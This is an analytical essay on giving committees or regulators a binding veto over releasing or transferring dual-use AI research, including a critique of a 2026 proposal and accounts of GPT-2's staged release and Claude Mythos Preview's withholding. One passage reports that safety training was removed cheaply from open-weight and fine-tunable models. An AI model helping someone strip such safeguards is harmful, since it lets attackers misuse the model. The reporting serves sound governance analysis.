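# Giving researchers or review bodies a binding right to halt the release or transfer of dual-use AI research: arguments for and against

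## What a binding right to halt AI research means

A binding right to halt AI research, or veto, is the power to stop the release, transfer or later use of AI work that could help someone cause serious harm. The veto holder may be the researchers who did the work, a committee or a government regulator, but not the work's owner or sponsor.

In most AI work, the company that builds a model decides when to release it, and the academic who writes a paper decides when to post it. Colleagues who object can argue or resign. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), a roboticist and an arms-control researcher, point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that regulation of nuclear and biological research, by contrast, covers which experiments scientists may do, where they may do them and whether they may publish. They found no specific regulation and little guidance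 for robotics. People disagree about whether AI should have something closer to the nuclear and biological model, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a veto would stop.

### Dual-use research

Dual-use research has legitimate uses, but its results could also help someone cause serious harm, including through weapons. For example, software that lets a small drone navigate by camera can help a delivery company get a parcel to the right doorstep, but it can also steer an explosive into a vehicle. Righetti and Boulanin cite open-source navigation software of this kind as a case where misuse in surveillance and drone strikes is easy to foresee.

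Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones around Betaflight, a free flight-control program for multi-rotor aircraft. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any combat use of its products, but fighting forces have still used them on a massive scale (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*).

"Dual use" has a narrower and a wider sense. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still commonly use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. The wider sense also includes cyberattacks and political manipulation. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of researchers who build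 language software, defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes accidental side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools built mainly to cause harm.

The definition of "dual-use" determines what a veto could cover. A veto that covered only military use would not stop a model that helps criminals write ransom notes. It might also block work that many people would defend, because military use is not necessarily misuse, as Righetti and Boulanin stress.

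### Four acts that a veto might stop

An idea may lead to harm through four acts: doing the research, publishing it, transferring it to a particular recipient, and using it later. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, sort the risks of military AI in a similar way, by how people develop, diffuse and use the technology. For a veto, it helps to split diffusion into publication and transfer, because someone who sells the work usually knows who will receive it, while someone who publishes it does not.

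Stopping the research itself is the most drastic option. If a committee had forbidden all work on camera navigation, it would have prevented the delivery drone along with the weapon. A committee also has the least evidence at this stage. Kaffee and colleagues cite Marchant and Pope, two critics of laws against whole lines of research, who argued that nobody can reliably predict which scientific advances will have harmful applications.

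Publication makes a paper, code or a trained model available to everyone. Release includes publication, but also covers opening access to a model that stays on its owner's computers. A veto holder at this point can examine a finished product but does not yet have a specific user to assess. Biology has a similar check. The servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk.

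Transfer means handing the work to a particular recipient by licence, sale, contract or export. A reviewer can therefore ask who the recipient is and what it wants the work for. If a university plans to license its navigation code to a firm that also supplies an air force, the reviewer can insist on a clause against weapons use or block the deal.

Downstream use is what recipients do with the research after its release or transfer. Evidence of harm is strongest at this stage because the harm occurs here, but outsiders have the least control. A system's purpose can change without another transfer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for disaster response, gives the examples of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance and a category designed to find people in need of rescue that becomes a marker of a security threat. If one agency runs both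 operations, a veto over transfers would never apply.

An early veto stops more legitimate work, and on weaker evidence, than a late one, but a late veto may come when there is little left to stop. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent proposal, would apply the veto to transfer and deployment and leave inquiry and publication free.

### Why the form of release matters

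A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Publishing the weights is called an open-weight release, and nobody can undo it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) a motivated person can still get a copy if anyone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. The same is true of a published paper. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release one-directional because an owner can release a closed model's weights at any time but no one can withdraw them afterwards.

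When a company instead provides access through its own servers, users send requests and get answers back, but the weights stay on those servers. The company can watch for abuse, close an account, return to an earlier version or apply a fix for every user at once. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cautions that developers of closed models can block malicious users "in theory". Cutting off access also doesn't retract answers users have already received, and thieves could copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025. Still, if someone discovers a danger a month after release, the company can shut off further access.

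A licence to a single recipient falls in between. The owner can withdraw permission, refuse updates or sue, but the recipient may still keep a working copy. The halt is legal rather than physical, and it depends on the owner discovering any breach.

Research can be released in part. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) sets out eight grades of availability: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. The less a developer shares, the more skill an outsider needs to rebuild the result. A veto holder could, for instance, allow the navigation paper to be published but block the release of the trained model.

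Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is cheap to remove once the weights are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections from a closed model through the service that let customers retrain it, but in that case the company can shut down the service. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower threshold than a model on a server.

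The order of steps then matters. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, in controlled settings. Wider access through servers followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A veto holder could have reversed the first two steps. Once the weights were published, a stop order to Z.AI would not have reached the people who had already downloaded the model.

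### Advice and veto

A veto holder's refusal binds the owner of the research, whereas the owner can go ahead despite an advisory reviewer's objection. An organisation chart may not show which power a committee has, because even a committee with an impressive title is advisory if the chief executive can overrule it. A company's own decision to hold a model back is voluntary restraint, which the company can reverse whenever it likes.

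In the United States, institutional review boards can veto medical research on human subjects. They examine it before it starts, and researchers who proceed without approval face sanctions, as do their institutions. Sahoo and colleagues treat these boards as a precedent but note that they protect only the people who take part in a study. The boards have no authority over harm to anyone else, dual-use concerns or what others do with the published findings. They could not halt a camera-navigation project that had no human subjects, for example.

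AI researchers mostly rely on their own judgement about misuse. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language software and got 48 complete responses, nearly all from Europe and North America. Among respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, yet 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they had from their institutions. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the results are consistent with a complaint Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards made in 2020, that responsible-innovation programmes have no common means of enforcement. They compared these programmes with export controls, which legally require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to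 foreign recipients.

### Questions to ask of any veto

Vetoes differ so much that a general verdict on them is worth little. Five questions bring out the differences.

- Who holds it? Researchers know the work best and may have the most to lose by objecting. A regulator has legal force and perhaps less understanding. It also matters whether the owner can dismiss the veto holder.
- Which act does it stop? A power over sales abroad is no help against a free download, and a power over release does not reach a customer who already has the model.
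- What evidence triggers it? The trigger might be a test that shows a dangerous ability, the identity of a buyer, a record of actual misuse, or plain suspicion. One common approach looks at marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues recommend it but warn that small additions, each acceptable alone, can build up over successive releases.
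- What happens if no decision is made? Under a licensing rule, silence blocks the transfer. Under a right to object, silence lets it through. A slow committee can thus kill a project in one system and wave it past in the other.
- Who hears appeals? An appeal to the veto holder's own superiors offers less protection than one to an independent body, and in a fast-moving field a late success may be worth nothing.

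### The main argument and the main objections

The main argument for a veto is that voluntary restraint disadvantages those who practise it. A laboratory that turns down a military contract loses the money, and a less scrupulous rival takes the work. Sahoo and colleagues call this adverse selection, because sensitive research ends up with the people least inclined to hold back. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink also see a collective action problem that self-governance will not solve, though they propose government intervention and minimum standards rather than a veto. A binding rule would put the same limit on everyone it covers, including whichever developer is most optimistic about the risk, and so would address what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

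Opponents worry about capture, in which a government, company or faction gains control of whoever holds the veto and uses it for its own ends. Righetti and Boulanin want the robotics community to consider screening high-risk publications, but they also warn that laboratories, companies or governments could exploit such screening to close off research.

A veto may also have a chilling effect, meaning that people drop, delay or hide lawful research because they fear being stopped or punished. This effect is hard to measure because abandoned projects never reach the veto holder and so aren't counted as refusals.

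Voters do not choose the members of a university committee or a company's safety board, so these bodies lack a democratic mandate. Reasonable people also disagree about how much risk a useful technology is worth. A body that can overrule both the owner and the researchers needs to explain who gave it that authority.

The remaining objection is that AI work is easy to copy. Sahoo and colleagues concede that repositories cannot stop users from downloading and modifying code and sharing it elsewhere, or enforce restrictions on users outside their legal jurisdiction. Rivals can also build their own versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a veto at one leading laboratory might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months.

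## The 2026 proposal for an institutional veto

The most detailed plan for a veto comes from Subramanyam Sahoo, an independent researcher, and co-authors at Meta, Amazon Web Services, Stanford and Northeastern University. They argue that AI research becomes military technology through routine decisions, such as taking a grant or signing a licence, and that a committee should be able to block any of them. The argument takes up about four pages, and a far longer appendix contains committee rules, sample contract clauses and a small mathematical model.

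### Why ethics review rarely stops anything

Universities and AI companies already produce ethics statements, impact assessments and codes of conduct. Sahoo and colleagues think these rarely change what happens, partly because too many people share the responsibility. Camera-navigation software might pass from a research group to its university's technology transfer office, which licenses inventions, then to a company and a military buyer. Everyone involved can say the decision was someone else's.

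Competition adds to the problem through adverse selection. What the proposal calls ethics laundering, in which paperwork replaces a decision, also adds to it. A team that has completed an impact assessment may feel it has dealt with the danger, even though the project goes ahead unchanged.

They offer little evidence of their own for this diagnosis. Their case histories cover facial recognition, autonomous systems funded by DARPA (the US military's research agency) and university partnerships with arms manufacturers. For each, they list moments when a university could have refused, but they do not identify a paper, licence or contract whose refusal would have kept a technology out of military hands.

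Grant documents provide better evidence on the blurring of responsibility. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder (2024) examined the US Defense Department's calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers. Widder argues that even calls for "basic research" drew academics into a war-fighting agenda, and that the label sheltered them from moral questions by obscuring how their work connects to weapons.

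### From grant to deployment

Suppose a defence agency offers a university money for work on camera navigation. Under the proposal, the technology transfer office or a grants administrator would have ten days to write a memo on the foreseeable military uses, how likely and how serious they are, and what conditions might reduce the risk. The committee would then have 30 days to decide. If it did not, the university could take the money.

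If the university later wanted to license the software, the technology transfer office would write another memo about the customer and its likely uses. The committee would approve the licence's limits on use. The customer would also have to report every year on where it used the software, submit to audits and cover the university's losses if a breach caused harm. Before anyone put the software into service, the committee would have a further 30 days to approve the deployment, ask for changes or refuse it.

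The committee has no vote when researchers post code or a model on a public site. Instead, the researchers would attach machine-readable conditions of use, and the site would restrict access accordingly. The plan is weakest here, even though nobody can reverse a public release.

The committee would have eight to ten members serving terms of two or three years. In a sample charter, the eight members are three faculty researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could request a veto. A veto would need five of the eight votes, and the committee would have to publish its decisions.

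A four–four split therefore lets the transfer go ahead. At the grant stage, a missed deadline has the same effect. For deployments, Sahoo and colleagues set a deadline but do not say what happens if the committee misses it. The default protects researchers from a committee that stalls, but it also suits a university that wants the money. The offices that write the memos also handle grants and licence fees, and a university could keep its own committee from blocking anything by giving it too few staff to meet in time.

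The committee could use its veto only on certain grounds, including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, breaches of international humanitarian law, and systems that enable forced displacement. The risk would have to be credible and documented.

The sample wording of the trigger is careless, though. It allows a veto if the research has a direct application to autonomous weapons *and* a defence agency funded it *or* a defence organisation has approached the researcher *or* the publication explicitly discusses weapons. Without brackets, a reader can't tell whether the last two conditions count on their own. If they do, an article warning against autonomous weapons would qualify for a veto. Even if they don't, researchers who write frankly about military uses risk a veto that more discreet colleagues avoid. The sample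 also exempts work of general use in autonomous systems unless there is specific evidence of a weapons application. The grant calls that Widder studied suggest that much military-funded research would count as general-use work.

A researcher whose work was vetoed could appeal to a university board that includes outside experts and community representatives. In principle, the researcher could argue that the veto is disproportionate, but under the sample procedure the board can reverse a decision only for an error of procedure or fact. The committee would review every veto after a year and could lift it if circumstances had changed.

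Universities that defied the committee would lose eligibility for future grants, and licensees that broke their terms could lose the licence. Sahoo and colleagues argue that none of this needs new government authority. But they also ask for a federal law protecting people who use the veto from retaliation, and they draft a federal regulation that would make the committees compulsory. A university could adopt the licence clauses now, but it could not make its competitors adopt them.

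The companies that build the leading AI models are mostly beyond the reach of the proposed veto, because they don't rely on a university office to license their work or on the research grants that would be used to enforce the committee's decisions. This is a serious gap, since the paper opens by objecting to the militarisation of large reasoning models.

### A model that assumes its answer

In the appendix, Sahoo and colleagues present what they call a toy model of why ethics review fails without a veto. In the model, the share of harm prevented is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how much ethics documentation there is, how enforceable responsibility is, and how much restraint the actors show.

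Enforceability falls as more actors share a decision. The formula divides responsibility equally among them and multiplies each share by the probability that all the others coordinate, at 0.95 for each. With six actors, enforceability is 0.95⁵/6, or about 0.13. Most of the drop comes from dividing by six, since coordination alone would reduce enforceability only to 0.77.

Restraint, written r, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each actor picks the r that maximises

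0.8(1 − r)r̄ + 0.3r − 0.6r²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term represents the military money available to an actor that does not hold back, and it grows when competitors do. The second is the reputational reward for restraint, and the third is its cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (0.3 − 0.8r̄)/1.2. If everyone makes the same choice, then r equals r̄, and both come to 0.15.

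Ethics review alone, with full documentation, prevents about 2% of the harm (1 × 0.13 × 0.15), while a veto that enforces restraint of 0.9 prevents 90%.

The contrast looks dramatic because Sahoo and colleagues assume that the veto works. Wherever a veto exists, they set enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto requires. Nobody in the model evades the committee, outvotes it or stalls until its time runs out. The list of parameters includes a shared cost of enforcement, but none of the equations uses it. A logical formula in the main text has the same flaw. Under this formula, ethical knowledge without authority always leads to militarisation, and a veto combined with an identified risk always prevents it.

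The two middle rows below follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in it. They separate the two things the veto supposedly achieves.

| Case, with full documentation | Enforceability | Restraint | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review only | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Veto concentrates responsibility, restraint stays the same | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Veto raises restraint, responsibility stays diffuse | 0.13 | 0.9 | 12% |
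| Veto does both | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

A committee that managed only one of the two would thus prevent 15% of the harm at most.

The model describes a fairly mild form of competition rather than adverse selection. Adverse selection would require actors who differ, so that scrupulous laboratories lose ground to unscrupulous ones, but here every actor has the same payoffs, makes the same choice and stays in the field. If the military money were removed from the formula, each actor would still choose restraint of only 0.25, so competition lowers restraint by just 0.10. The rest of the shortfall comes from the assumption that restraint is costly and poorly rewarded.

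A real veto would not cover everyone. The paper leaves this case out, so the figures here are an illustration using its formula, not results from Sahoo and colleagues. Suppose a veto holds half of a large field to restraint of 0.9 and leaves the other half free. Even if the free half showed no restraint, the average would be 0.45. An uncovered actor facing that average would do best with r = (0.3 − 0.36)/1.2, which is below zero, so it would choose zero. Actors outside the veto would therefore give up the little restraint they had, and they would do so once the veto covered about 42% of the field.

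Average restraint still triples, from 0.15 to 0.45. The amount of harm this prevents depends on how much of the refused work others take on. If they take on none, and both halves would have done equal harm, the veto prevents 45% of the harm. If uncovered competitors take on half of the refused work, it prevents about 23%, and if they take on all of it, the veto prevents none. The case for a partial veto depends largely on this displacement rate, which the published model does not include.

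### Nuclear inspectors

Sahoo and colleagues also argue from history that this kind of veto already works in nuclear inspection, medical research and export control.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into making them. Under its statute, inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes them to the Board of Governors, and the board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can only cut off nuclear assistance, call for the return of materials and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions*, likewise describe the specific sanctions in the agency's system as nuclear ones that go no further than withdrawing assistance.

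According to the proposal, the agency cannot impose wider sanctions, but referral to the Security Council is automatic and no single state could shield a violator. Iran is a counterexample to the last two claims. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The council then adopted six resolutions on Iran by 2010, four of which imposed restrictions.

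The board made another finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that referral required a separate resolution. The board passed it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Both countries can veto enforcement by the Security Council, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

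Inspectors also depend on access. The Congressional Research Service notes that in practice they can mostly visit only sites that a government has declared. They have carried out almost no checks in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026.

The system may still have done a great deal of good. Sahoo and colleagues point out that nine states have nuclear weapons, although forecasts had suggested 20 or 30 would by the 1980s. Inspection probably deserves some of the credit, along with military alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb. But this is evidence for independent inspection more than for a veto. A university committee modeled on this system could audit a licensee and report a breach, but would then have to wait for someone else to act. It would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium, because nobody can count the copies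 of a program.

### Medical review boards

Human-subjects review boards are a closer match. They can refuse a study or require changes to it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). They can also stop a study that is under way, according to the Code's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. Officials at the institution can't approve a study that the board hasn't approved, though they can reject one that it has, according to Marywood University's rules for researchers.

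The boards also have a stricter default than the proposed veto committee. A study that goes to a full meeting needs the approval of a majority of the members present, so a tie stops it, whereas a tie on the veto committee would let a weapons licence through.

However, the federal rules exclude the judgement that a dual-use veto requires. When a board weighs risks, it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The Code of Federal Regulations gives effects on public policy as its example, but the wording is broad enough to cover a weapon built from published results. The omission of military use from the boards' review is therefore deliberate, rather than an oversight that a new committee could correct.

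Sahoo and colleagues overstate the limits of review boards when they say the boards have no authority over harm to people outside a study. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimise research risks to people who are not subjects. That could protect someone who catches an infection from a trial participant, but it would not protect someone killed years later by a drone that uses a published method.

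The boards show that universities can function with a committee whose refusal is final, and that a condition on federal funding is enough to create one. But they are poor evidence that such a committee can predict how other people will use an idea.

Export controls, the remaining precedent, do stop transfers, and Sahoo and colleagues cite penalties of up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. But the government holds this veto and uses it to keep technology from foreign recipients. The controls do not protect against a sale to the government's own armed forces, the kind of transfer that most concerns Sahoo and colleagues.

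### The publication exemption

Parts of the proposal conflict with its promise to leave publication free. A sample grant condition would require a committee to review work on autonomous systems before publication. The section on facial recognition suggests that a veto review could have covered individual papers. The draft federal regulation goes further and would require universities to follow a committee's recommendation of "research refusal".

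These passages could be consistent if the review before publication is advisory. The committee could then attach conditions to a paper or warn its authors, but bind them only when someone wanted a licence. Sahoo and colleagues do not say this explicitly, and the word "refusal" is hard to reconcile with an advisory review.

The plan has a serious drawback whether or not it exempts publication. If publication is exempt, researchers can post the navigation code alongside the paper, and the air force's supplier will not need a licence that the committee could refuse. If publication is not exempt, the committee can censor science, and the authors lose their best answer to critics who fear censorship. A workable rule would probably exempt the paper and give the committee a vote on the trained model.

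They also want conferences to require a statement of foreseeable military uses, and they write that conferences do not systematically assess such risks. That claim needs some qualification, since NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, recruited ethics reviewers for its 2026 meeting and asked them to review up to five papers each. An ethics review does not necessarily cover weapons, but conferences could build on the existing process.

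### Votes for affected communities

Sahoo and colleagues believe that the people most exposed to military AI should lead its governance, namely populations under automated targeting, minorities under surveillance and migrants whom governments track with biometrics. These people may know how a system behaves in use and which harms matter most to those who live with it, and they have no share in the licence fee.

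Affected communities would appoint two or three of their own members to the veto committee. The university would pay these members $50 to $100 an hour or an annual stipend, and would also cover independent legal advice, travel and interpreters. These are some of the most practical details in the plan, because outsiders are easier to ignore when they are unpaid and have no lawyer. Medical boards give outsiders a much smaller role. They must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one from a nonscientific field. A board that often reviews research on prisoners must also consider adding someone who has worked with prisoners, but that person need not be a prisoner.

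The proposal's voting rules, however, fall well short of its principle that affected communities should control governance and hold veto authority directly. Community representatives hold only two of the eight seats. They need three allies to impose a veto, while the three researchers need only one ally to prevent it.

Giving communities a veto of their own would create harder problems. Someone has to decide which communities a piece of software affects. Ukrainians under attack may want better drone navigation, while people elsewhere who fear drone strikes may not, and both groups have a good claim to a seat. A general-purpose language model affects nearly everyone. Representatives also depend on whoever appoints them, and a government that persecutes a minority can set up an association it controls to speak for that minority. The argument from local knowledge supports giving communities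 seats, votes and the right to open a case, as the sample charter does, but does not by itself support giving them sole control.

### Replies to the main objections

Sahoo and colleagues accept that a government could capture the veto and use it to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. They argue that some risk of abuse is better than no governance and certain militarisation, but those are not the only options, since export controls already exist and other reforms are possible. Their proposed safeguards, including narrow triggers, mixed membership, public decisions, appeals and international observers, would make it hard for one official to misuse the committee quietly. But their enforcement plan creates another route to capture. If universities must run a committee to receive federal grants, the government can rewrite the list of forbidden uses through the grant conditions. A military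 funder such as DARPA also has little reason to require a committee that could reject its projects.

The authors expect the veto to slow research only modestly, by 30 to 60 days in projects that last years. That is plausible for a single decision, since the memo and the committee's deadline come to 40 days at the grant stage. But a project that moved from grant to licence to deployment would be reviewed three times, and the sample appeal procedure has no deadline. The chilling effect may do more harm than the delays, and the authors cite no measurements of the effects of earlier controls. They also argue that a universal veto would burden everyone equally, but they concede elsewhere that national funding rules are less effective without international coordination. They are more convincing when they argue that the balance between speed and safety is a question of values, and that critics who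 put speed first should say so openly.

Their answer on democratic legitimacy is the least convincing. They propose transparent appointments or elections by researchers, public meetings, fixed terms and a base in democratic institutions, in which they include universities. Yet they acknowledge among the limitations that a veto would not democratise university governance. A committee elected by researchers would also answer to them rather than to the public affected by its decisions. For licences, a simpler defence is that a university that declines to sell its own software is not ruling over anybody and can delegate that decision to a committee. This defence does not cover a nationwide condition on grants, which would need the authority of a legislature.

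### Regulating the weapon instead

A rival approach would leave research alone and regulate what armies build with it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), from Harvard and the US Army War College, worry that governments unsure of AI's military importance will overreact by imposing publication blackouts and restricting researchers' travel. They think clear rules for weapons would help keep civilian research open.

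The proposal would apply stricter oversight to military systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions about lethal force, whether it fires a weapon or only advises the officer who does. A planning system that recommends targets would qualify, but the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, would not, because it follows simple rules to home in on radar signals.

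Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. Other systems would have to pass tests under stress and in new environments. A targeting model trained in forests, for instance, might mistake one vehicle for another in a desert. A standing international consortium would write the standards and revise them as the technology changed.

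Under this approach, examiners have better evidence than a veto committee would, because they can test a finished weapon instead of guessing what a navigation paper will lead to. The approach also gives a government no excuse to stop the paper. But states would join the consortium voluntarily, and each would test its own weapons with its own staff. Nobody outside the government could halt a deployment. Civilian surveillance, which Sahoo and colleagues also want to prevent, falls outside the scheme unless it feeds into the use of force.

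The two plans overlap more than their titles suggest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to disclose military funding and to keep students out of classified work unless the students choose it. They also suggest that institutions consider review boards for the civil-military implications of AI projects, provided basic science stays unrestricted. A university could run such a board even if its government tested weapons.

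The deeper disagreement is about what makes military AI objectionable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object chiefly to systems that are unpredictable, opaque or beyond human control, and they count poor military performance among the dangers. Sahoo and colleagues object in many cases to militarisation itself, even when the system works well. A drone that identified its targets accurately and behaved predictably could pass the tests for weapons, but a veto committee might still refuse to license its guidance software.

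## Voluntary withholding: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Without a veto, the main check on a dangerous release is the developer's restraint. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, from the general public. Each company decided for itself what to withhold and for how long, and outsiders who disagreed had no one to appeal to.

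### GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. It published a paper and a smaller model with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

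OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

The company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Outside partners studied the larger models before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the best GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their own ideology.

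By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Before the November release, a team at Brown University published its own full-sized version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no language modelling experience could replicate the model using about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that releasing it was reasonable because many others could do the same, and because such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

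When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Readers at Cornell had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the fear was exaggerated. The second seems more likely, because the August version was almost as convincing and had been public for months. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and a few months is a short time to look for propaganda meant to pass as human writing.

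The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model led to some research on persuasion and detection, and to a public debate about how to publish AI work. It mostly burdened outside researchers, who could not study or build on the full model unless they became partners or paid to rebuild it.

OpenAI's rivals showed more restraint than one might expect. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. But one team's release was enough to make a full-sized model public. By November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released models larger than its own since August. It kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

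Many researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was misguided. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, regardless of whether it was right to withhold the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded a gradual release but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

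### The argument over publication norms

Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such disagreements to different beliefs about how dangerous the research is, whether withholding it will work, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who thinks GPT-2 was harmless might still support the delay as practice for a later model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made roughly this case to MIT Technology Review, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

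People defend openness for good reason. If only a few wealthy laboratories can examine the strongest models, those laboratories gain power over everyone else. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought established procedures for publication decisions would reduce this danger.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed panels of outside experts to help with these decisions, along with a record of papers rejected as too risky. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who got early access to a model. Auditors chosen by the developer might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry. The board would not have had a veto over the release itself.

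Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, between the last two GPT-2 releases, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Most (84%) said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

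These figures do not show majority support for a veto, because the survey described pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. An institution could do that and still publish. The answers are also seven years old and predate models that can attack real software.

Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after advice from ethics reviewers. The decision was binding for the conference, but the authors could still post their papers elsewhere.

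Staged release also depends on keeping the model secure between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model could also write working attacks with little or no human guidance.

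This was better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had predicted misuse from samples of text, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

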